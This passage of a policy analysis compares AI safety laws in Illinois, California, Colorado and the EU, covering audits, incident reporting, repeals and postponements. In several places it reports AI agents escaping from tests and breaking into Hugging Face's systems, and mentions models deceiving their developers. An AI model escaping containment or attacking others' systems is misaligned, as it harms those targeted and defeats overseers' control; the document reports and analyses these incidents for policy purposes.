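Illinois adopted the shared text and added the audit requirement that California had deleted. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely mirrors SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. It also requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices every year from 2028, two years earlier than California's deleted clause would have. Dunne (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction imposes this duty.

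Under the California law, outsiders can read a company's plan but can't easily check whether the company follows it. An auditor can look at internal test results and ask why the company released a model before finishing a test it had promised. If an Illinois audit leads a developer to fix its testing, Californians get the safer model too, much as EU rules can change products sold elsewhere through the Brussels Effect.

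The audits' effect will depend on what auditors measure. The clause California deleted would have had them check whether a company followed its own plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could have passed easily. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor the same incentive that led credit-rating agencies to give overly favorable ratings before 2008. The 2028 date also leaves time for a postponement, which Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts if few developers have prepared.

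Two Californian measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who audit AI. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal by Senator Jerry McNerney that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, with some protection from lawsuits for developers that passed. This is close to Ball's plan for private governance. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, which originally proposed a register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Neither original proposal required developers to undergo an audit. The measures could still make Illinois's audit requirement more useful, because an audit provides little assurance if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

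### What the first year of SB 53 shows

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is little evidence about compliance, and the state's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat as unresolved how detailed a company's plan should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Until California decides how much detail to require, a company can meet the duty to publish with a plan so vague that it cannot be violated. Published plans are therefore weak evidence that developers have become more careful, especially since several developers had voluntarily published similar documents before the law existed.

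Incident reporting has a more definite weakness. The July 2025 text covered any loss of control over a model that resulted in property damage. The final text covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 but injured nobody, so the enacted law may not have required a report of one of the most serious AI incidents so far. The public learned of it because the companies disclosed it. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs better information about serious incidents, though they consider the law a "critical first step" that mainly produces evidence for later policy.

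### Did the industry win, or was it a first step?

On one reading, the industry removed every provision that could have stopped it from doing something profitable. The ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown duty and liability all failed in California, and the ban failed again in New York. The surviving provisions mostly require companies to describe what they already do. CSIS describes the same pattern in milder terms, noting that the heaviest proposals failed and that laws close to industry practice passed. Peltzman's theory also predicts this dilution. The companies' changing complaints fit this reading too. Transformer reports that after SB 53 dropped liability, they stopped warning that small firms would be put out of business and objected to needless paperwork and the exposure of trade secrets. This suggests that some of them would have found fault with any version.

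Defenders of the second reading reply that a modest law is easier to build on than a defeated bill. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, compares the three laws and concludes that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dunne thinks the laws look intentionally coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee that doing nothing would be worse for innovation too, because a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction.

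The shared wording doesn't show which reading is right, because the industry lobbied for identical text in New York. Illinois's audit requirement is better evidence. Audit requirements had failed twice elsewhere, and if companies could simply veto whatever binds them, it is hard to explain how one became law within a year of being deleted in California. The first law may have made the difference by making an audit requirement less expensive to add. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to write a plan, build a reporting system and pay an auditor all at once. By 2026 the large developers already had the plan and the reporting system, so Illinois's law added only the audit. Peltzman's regulator would allow a stricter rule when each step costs the companies less.

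But the progress has been in checking and reporting. No state has brought back the power to stop a dangerous release, and a developer that publishes an honest account of a serious risk may still release the model. The second reading therefore explains the audits well, but it is only a hope that the rest will follow. It also doesn't justify California's decision in September 2025 to delete the audit duty from SB 53. The audits would not have started until 2030, more than four years later, so legislators could have kept them and still started modestly.

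### The three questions

**What did the best assessment of the time recommend?** SB 1047 had no such assessment, so its veto did not go against expert advice. SB 53 had an unusually suitable one, a report the governor had commissioned. California followed the report's recommendations on published plans and, in part, on incident reports, but departed from them on outside assessment and whistleblowers. New York and Illinois could draw on the same report, and Illinois came closest of the three states to following it.

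The reasons for weakening the bills were mixed. Newsom's veto combined a sound demand for evidence, objections to the bill's design that his later choices contradict, and concern for the state's AI companies. The late changes to SB 53 came with almost no public explanation. The one good practical objection to audits was the shortage of auditors, and the July text had already addressed it by delaying audits until 2030. The remaining likely explanations are cost, trade secrets and the need for the governor's signature, and only the first two bear on whether audits are worthwhile. California's lawmakers had also heard that AI could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030. If the law had cost each of the five companies it covers $40 million a year, the total would have been $200 million, or 0.05% of $400 billion. The possible $400 billion gain is a reason to weaken the law only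 if the law would have driven away a noticeable part of the industry, and nobody showed that audits would.

The June 2025 report had described growing evidence of severe risks, including AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and nothing published in the following three months supported the weakening. By the time Illinois acted, the evidence of risk was stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and CSIS credits this with reviving concern about safety even in a White House hostile to regulation. Illinois's legislators may not have had Mythos in mind, but they did move towards stricter rules as the evidence of risk grew.

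California therefore probably has a policy gap on audits and whistleblowers, though nobody can measure its size. An audit requirement was lawful, the state's own experts had recommended outside assessment, and a committee had found a way to phase it in. A governor's reluctance to sign such a provision does not make it unavailable. The case that SB 1047 was the best available policy is much weaker, because its ban depended on judging when a risk of catastrophe was unreasonable, and in 2024 neither the developers nor the state could reliably measure that.

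## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act addressed discrimination in ordinary decisions, such as a bank's software rejecting loan applicants because of their race. It did not address catastrophes, so its repeal does not show how a state would weigh a small chance of disaster. The repeal does show that a protection can be lost before it takes effect, even after a legislature has passed it and a governor has signed it. The same could happen to Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028.

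### What the law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, meaning one about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, disability or race, whether or not anyone intended it.

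"Reasonable care" is vague, so the law specified how companies could show it. A deployer had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. In an enforcement case, a court would presume that a company that met these duties had taken reasonable care.

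Consumer advocates had wanted a stronger law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun (2024) that enforcement was very weak and the exemption for small businesses far too broad. But he thought the law was as good as he could hope for, given that it basically derived from model legislation by a company that sells hiring software. Workday, a large seller of such software, said it had not worked with Colorado's lawmakers but welcomed the law and hoped other states would copy it.

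### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 17 May 2024, "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He worried about the law's effect on Colorado's AI industry and about a patchwork of state rules. There had been talk of a veto, but Polis told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to improve it. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* remarked that his signing statement could have been a veto notice.

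Four weeks later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it and said they were open to a delay. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) recounts that amendments stalled in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis called that August. Rodriguez then proposed delaying the law's start to 30 June 2026, and the legislature agreed. Polis convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

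On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser to block the law. The US Justice Department asked to join the suit on 24 April, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three days later, at the parties' joint request, the court temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the law. No judge has ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

The suits made the old law riskier to keep, but they probably weren't the main cause of the repeal. Mondaq attributes the court's order to the expectation that the working group's bill would soon replace the law, and The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) finds that the legislature adopted the group's framework largely intact.

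Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, according to the bill's official history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May, the House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez had also sponsored the first law. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he called that law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

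Companies' duties under the new law begin on 1 January 2027, but enforcement will start later. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the court's order also covers the replacement law. xAI has 28 days after Weiser adopts his final rules under the law to ask for an injunction, and Weiser can't pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides on that request. He had not adopted the rules by 26 October, and his legal deadline is 1 January. If he adopts them that day and xAI uses all its time, he can't pursue violations that occur before mid-February, even if the court rules immediately.

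As of December 2026, Colorado has enforced neither the 2024 law, which Polis signed 31 months earlier, nor the second law. The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 law may have been in force since 30 June. Lawyers treat it as defunct, though, and Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

### The two laws compared

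The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, a stricter test than the repealed act's "substantial factor". The bill excludes legal services and most uses in health care.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; older discrimination laws still apply | Dropped |
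| Risk management | Deployers must run a programme | None | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | None | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning of likely discrimination | None | Dropped |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Uses, training data, limits, and how they tested for bias | Uses, training data, limits, and instructions for human review | Narrowed |
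| Notice before a decision | Notice and a description of the system | Notice; a prominent public posting is enough | Narrowed |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution and the data used | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role; more on request | Changed |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, opinions or predictions | Clarified |
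| Challenge to an adverse decision | Appeal | Review by a trained person who can override the tool, if commercially reasonable | Changed |

Colorado dropped the duties that would have required companies to look for discrimination and kept most of the rights of individuals who suspect it. The rights and the duties are poor substitutes for each other. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups apply to a large employer, whose software rejects 700 from one group and 800 from the other. The software has probably denied the second group 100 interviews, but none of the 800 can tell whether they are among the 100. A human reviewer who reconsiders one application at a time can't see the pattern either. A yearly assessment could reveal it if the employer compared the two groups' rejection rates.

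Opponents of the 2024 law had noticed the same difficulty. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that people wouldn't know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them, so they would appeal any decision they disliked. That is a fair objection to a right of appeal, but people's inability to detect discrimination themselves is also a good reason to require the impact assessments.

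The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes the opposite view, describing the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes.

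Jones Walker, a law firm that advises companies, finds that some of the duties Colorado kept or added may be harder to meet than the old ones. Under the 2024 law, one impact assessment could cover several similar systems for a year. Under the new law, an employer that rejects 1,500 applicants using a covered tool has to send 1,500 explanations within 30 days, and if 2% of the applicants ask for a review, a trained person has to reconsider 30 decisions. Weiser's interim rules would require the employer to acknowledge each request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The 2024 law also required explanations and offered appeals. The new law is more exact about what a proper review involves, but the phrase "commercially reasonable" may let companies refuse expensive reviews.

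The new law is stricter in a few other ways. It confirms that people can sue both developers and deployers under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and it voids contracts in which one company agrees to pay for another's discrimination. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the law also removes the old exemption for small businesses and sets a maximum fine of $20,000 per violation. But until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before Weiser can sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 budget year, enough for two-fifths of one employee. With so little money for enforcement, the public may get much less protection than the law provides on paper.

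### Did companies leave?

Business groups had warned that the 2024 law would drive companies away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Polis that the costs of compliance and lawsuits could keep small firms from using AI at all. The technology association said the law would discourage developers from doing business in the state. A week after the signing, AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), written on behalf of organisations with thousands of member companies, predicted that the law would harm start-ups and Colorado's economic growth.

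Palantir, a data-analytics firm and Colorado's largest public company, is the best candidate for a company that left because of the AI law. It announced on 17 February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Rutledge (2026), in *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida*, blames the law because Palantir had mentioned it in an annual report. But Colorado Politics' *Potential clues?* (2026) describes such passages as risks of doing business in the state, and companies tell investors about many risks that don't lead them to move.

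Palantir gave no reason for the move. It made the announcement in a single sentence, apparently without warning the governor (Oreskovic, 2026, *As AI looms over the iPhone’s future, Apple is hedging its bets*). Other explanations are plausible. Colorado Politics' *Palantir moves HQ from Denver to Miami* (2026) mentions protests and vandalism at the company's new Denver site over its government contracts, and co-founder Peter Thiel's growing presence in Miami. The new headquarters was at first a co-working space, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026), so the announcement doesn't show that many jobs moved either.

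Moving to Florida would not have freed Palantir from the law, which covered any company doing business in Colorado. A company could have avoided the law by giving up its Colorado customers, and a threat to do so is more credible than it would be in California because fewer than 2% of Americans live in Colorado. There is no public evidence that any company withheld a product from the state because of the law. That doesn't prove the warnings were empty, because companies had little reason to withdraw anything while the law was not yet in effect.

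### The long wait before the start date

Polis might have vetoed the bill if it had taken effect immediately, so the long delay before its effective date probably helped it become law. The delay also gave opponents three more legislative sessions in which to change it, two in 2025 and one in 2026. If opponents have a 30% chance of winning in any one session, a law has a 34% chance of surviving all three.

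Companies also have more to gain from repeal before a law starts than afterwards. Suppose a law costs a company 10 to prepare for and 2 a year to follow. Over five years, repeal just before the start date saves an unprepared company 20, while repeal a year later saves it only 8. Lobbying should therefore be most intense as the deadline approaches.

A law's supporters are weakest before it takes effect, because it has not yet helped anyone. Once it is in force, they may be able to point to an applicant who got a job on appeal or a lender that found and fixed a biased system. Until then, they have only predictions, and public attention can fade quickly, as it did with flood protection in New Orleans. Colorado's organised advocates did stay involved, and some sat on the working group. But they were negotiating the law's replacement with a governor who had doubted the law from the beginning and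 had since backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*.

Early promises to revise a law also discourage companies from preparing for it, which is the time inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Companies that built their compliance programmes around impact assessments spent money on a duty that has disappeared. Waiting would have saved that money, so companies may well wait next time. On 26 October 2026, business groups were already asking Weiser to reconsider the rules for the replacement law and complaining about the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

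The delay had a reasonable purpose. The technology association had called the lawmaking rushed, and it is better to fix a bad rule before companies spend money complying with it. Colorado could have started the cheapest duties early, but lawmakers rewrote the law before it took effect. If developers had begun reporting suspected discrimination to the attorney general in 2025, lawmakers would have had some evidence in 2026 about how common it was and which duties were worth keeping.

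### The three questions

No independent study of costs and benefits seems to have guided either law. The working group had relevant expertise, but many members had a large stake in the result, so its framework was a negotiated settlement rather than an assessment. The framework's near-unanimous support in the legislature is some evidence that the compromise was workable. Under Becker's theory, that support would also suggest that the old law cost companies more than it was worth to everyone else. But the people whom biased software turns down are scattered and mostly don't know it happened to them, so they would have difficulty applying political pressure.

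The reasons for weakening the law concerned its design and competing goals, not the risk. Polis never denied that AI could discriminate. Some of the design complaints were sound, and the replacement addresses them by narrowing the definition of covered tools and accepting notices that lenders already send under federal law. But those complaints don't explain why lawmakers removed the assessments completely, since the 2024 law already let a company use one assessment for similar systems and reuse an assessment it had made under another law. Concern for small firms doesn't explain the removal either, because lawmakers could have kept the assessments for large companies only. They more likely removed the assessments because Polis and the companies wanted lower costs and a better climate for investment.

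No new evidence showed that discrimination was rarer than lawmakers had thought. Palantir's departure was at best ambiguous evidence about costs. The federal suit made it more likely that a court would strike the law down, which would have made it unavailable. But no court had ruled, and the risk of losing on equal protection was not obviously a reason to stop companies from testing their own software.

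Colorado therefore probably has a policy gap, though a smaller one than "repeal" suggests. The 2024 law was broad, sometimes vague, and weak on enforcement, so it may not have been the best available policy. Keeping the new individual rights and requiring the largest deployers to test for bias every year would probably have been better than either law.

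## The European Union's postponement of its AI Act

Colorado's repealed law and the European Union's AI Act both set rules for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and both governments postponed those rules before they took effect. But the EU hasn't repealed its rules, and it has begun to enforce the part of the Act that covers the most capable AI models.

### How the Act sorts AI

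The AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others qualify because they affect the safety of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly need labels, and the Act sets few or no requirements for most other AI systems.

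General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, since the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The Act therefore regulates them separately. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

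### The dispute over foundation models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021 without specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted to add some for "foundation models", then the usual name for large general-purpose models. In November 2023, while Parliament was negotiating the final text with the member states, France, Germany and Italy objected to these duties. They opposed what Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) translates as "untested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that their proposal included no penalties at first.

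According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. That is often true, because a model that is harmless in a video game may be dangerous in a hospital. But a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous before anyone builds a product with it. Regulating only the applications can also be wasteful. If 1,000 companies build on one faulty model, each has to look for the fault separately, and none of them can retrain the model to remove it.

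The governments also had companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models and wanted lighter rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was advising Mistral. Lancieri and colleagues say Mistral has partly captured EU regulators, but only in passing and without setting out the evidence.

The outcome gives the claim only limited support. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable, and the final Act backs them with fines. The three governments still won some concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, smaller models have lighter duties, and openly released models below the upper tier are exempt from some of the paperwork. These terms suited Mistral, which released many of its models openly. But small models are usually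 less dangerous, so the terms may also have been sensible, and they don't show that policy moved away from the public interest.

### The Digital Omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He estimated that Europe needed €750 billion to €800 billion more investment a year. He argued that complex and overlapping rules, including the AI Act, could hold back European AI companies. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

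The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents the changes as part of a wider programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. The Commission's specific reasons for the delay were that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems, member states were late in naming enforcement authorities, and the Commission was still writing its own guidelines. It argued that keeping the August 2026 date would raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

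The Commission didn't carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and wrote that there were no options it could meaningfully compare. It relied mainly on internal analysis and on consultations, which drew 718 responses in a first round, 513 in a second and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. It estimated that the amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs.

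The Commission could have proposed a shorter delay, or postponed only the duties that depend on standards. The savings come to less than €1 for each EU resident. Even if companies saved the full amount every year, it would be less than 0.06% of the investment Draghi called for. The Commission expected other benefits that it couldn't quantify, so the true gain may be larger. But its memorandum includes no estimate of the value of the protection people would lose during the delay, so its figures can't show whether the delay was worthwhile.

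The member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Provision | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
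|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after support is ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it |
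| Registration of systems that a company judges exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Dropped | Required, in a simpler form |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | Six more months | Four more months |
| Definition of a "safety component" | Broad | No change | Narrower |
| AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | No change | Mostly under the machinery law |
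| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No change | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and the member states made the Commission's proposal stricter in some places and looser in others. They kept the registration duty and a weaker duty to train staff, and they added the bans. They also narrowed the rules for safety components and machinery, although the Commission hadn't proposed doing so.

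### How much delay did late standards justify?

A technical standard turns a general duty into something closer to a checklist, and EU law presumes that a company that follows the standard has met the duty. Companies can comply without a standard, but they have to work out what the duty requires and may have to redo the work later. Suppose preparing a product costs €300,000 without a standard and €200,000 with one. Waiting for the standard saves €100,000, which is a good reason to wait if the protection lost in the meantime is worth less than that.

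Delay saves companies more on some duties than on others. The 2024 Act required employers to tell their workers when they use a high-risk AI system, and required companies to tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them. Telling workers costs about the same whether or not a standard exists, so waiting saves almost nothing. The Omnibus postponed both duties along with the technical ones. Companies needed to know which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines on that were unfinished when it made its proposal, but finishing them shouldn't take another 16 months.

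The shortage of certification bodies justifies even less of the delay for hiring and credit systems. The European Union notes in the law's preamble that, among the listed high-risk uses, such bodies currently matter only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. For the others, including hiring and credit, companies assess their own systems.

The Commission's original plan, which tied the start date to the standards being ready, fitted its reasons for the delay better than the final law's fixed dates do. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, the duties for hiring and credit would have started on 1 June 2027, six months earlier than they now will. But companies can plan for fixed dates. Companies also help write the standards, so a start date that depended on the standards would have given them a reason to work slowly. Under the final law,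 the public has to wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late, companies can make the same argument for another postponement.

For some products the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A system is exempt if its developer sold at least one unit of the same type and model before the rules start and the design hasn't changed significantly since. A developer that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption, but the postponement gives developers 16 more months to obtain it.

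Late standards don't explain why the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component or moved machinery to another law, though both changes may still be reasonable. The new definition excludes AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or performance, but it still covers any component whose failure would endanger people. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

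The late standards therefore justified postponing only the technical duties, and only until companies had the standards and some time to apply them, even if that came before the later date.

### Lobbying and objections

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused within days, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The sequence suggests the companies had some influence, but the approaching deadline and the missing standards could also have changed the Commission's mind. The Commission also held what it called a large number of bilateral meetings that year, but its proposal does not name the participants.

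AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because Germany exports a lot of machinery.

More than 120 civil society groups warned in November 2025 that the wider digital package would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules in principle but expressed concern about the delay. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, and opposed dropping the registration duty and the duty to train staff. Lawmakers partly met their objections on registration and training but still postponed the high-risk duties.

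### What went ahead

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with $10 billion in sales, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum fine for a violation in California.

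Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", a term that elsewhere in the Act describes a request that companies may decline. The difference hasn't mattered yet for the safety questions, because all the companies answered them, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais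 explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

The AI Office faced a harder case when AI agents escaped from tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to get their advanced models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

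On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. Four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had not publicly opened any. In Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for firm enforcement, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

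The Commission may also find that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents had escaped from tests. If the exemption applies, Europe's rules for the most capable models don't cover the stage at which those models attacked other companies.

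The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on them are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The EU was willing to start these rules before finishing the guidance. But a ban on apps that undress people in photographs is easier to follow than a duty to manage risks. The ban also had a visible cause, as the Commission had begun investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, in January 2026 after sexually explicit images made with its AI tool Grok appeared there.

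### Why the duties on the most capable models survived

Olson's theory seems to predict the opposite result, since a few large developers should organise more easily than thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers. But many of those firms had organised into trade associations long before the AI Act. The firms also have more of the political weight Callander describes, because they employ people in every member state, while the leading AI developers have few employees in Europe.

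Most of those developers are also American, so European governments had less reason to defend them. In 2023 France and Germany had hoped for national champions. Two years later, Germany's Aleph Alpha had largely stopped competing to build the largest models, and France's Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice. Ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral had also signed the request for a pause, and the American companies had a powerful ally in President Trump. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The EU still began enforcing its rules on AI models a few days later.

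The best-supported explanation is that the rules for general-purpose models were ready and the high-risk rules were not. The code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, developers of these models had been subject to their duties for three months and had already paid part of the cost of complying, so a pause would have saved them less. The high-risk duties hadn't started, and the standards for them didn't exist.

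The number of companies probably affected readiness too. A code for a few dozen developers is easier to write than standards that suit hiring tools, medical devices and border checks. France, Germany and Italy may have helped the binding rules survive by insisting on codes in 2023, because the EU could finish a code sooner than a formal standard. The Hugging Face attack can't explain why the Commission left the duties on these models in place, because it happened in July 2026, eight months after that decision.

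### The three questions

No suitable assessment guided either decision. The impact assessment for the original Act came out in 2021, before ChatGPT, and in 2025 the Commission chose not to make a new one. The data protection authorities came closest to an independent view of the Omnibus, and they favoured keeping some of the original dates. But their task is to protect privacy and other rights, so they had less reason to weigh the costs to companies.

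In 2023 the three governments objected to the rule's design and also wanted to protect their own companies. Lawmakers likewise had both a design problem and a competing goal in mind when they passed the Omnibus. Missing standards were a real defect in the high-risk rules, but competitiveness better explains why lawmakers also postponed duties that needed no standard.

The missing standards supported some delay because they were new evidence that compliance would cost more than lawmakers had expected. But the Commission gave no evidence that faulty hiring software or medical AI was less dangerous than lawmakers had believed in 2024. When new evidence of harm from sexual deepfakes appeared, lawmakers made the law stricter.

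The Omnibus therefore probably leaves a policy gap, though a smaller one than the length of the delay suggests. The EU could have started the duties to inform workers and the public in August 2026, and the technical duties six or twelve months after the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The Commission had already drafted this timetable for the technical duties. The 2023 dispute probably left a much smaller gap, because the binding duties survived it.

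## Federal preemption and the 2026 midterm elections

The European Union's AI Act, even after its postponement, gives companies one set of rules for 27 countries. The United States has no such law, so a company that sells AI nationwide has to follow each state's laws. Much of the technology industry wants Congress to preempt, or override, those state laws. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, as the federal minimum wage does, while a federal ceiling prevents states from requiring more.

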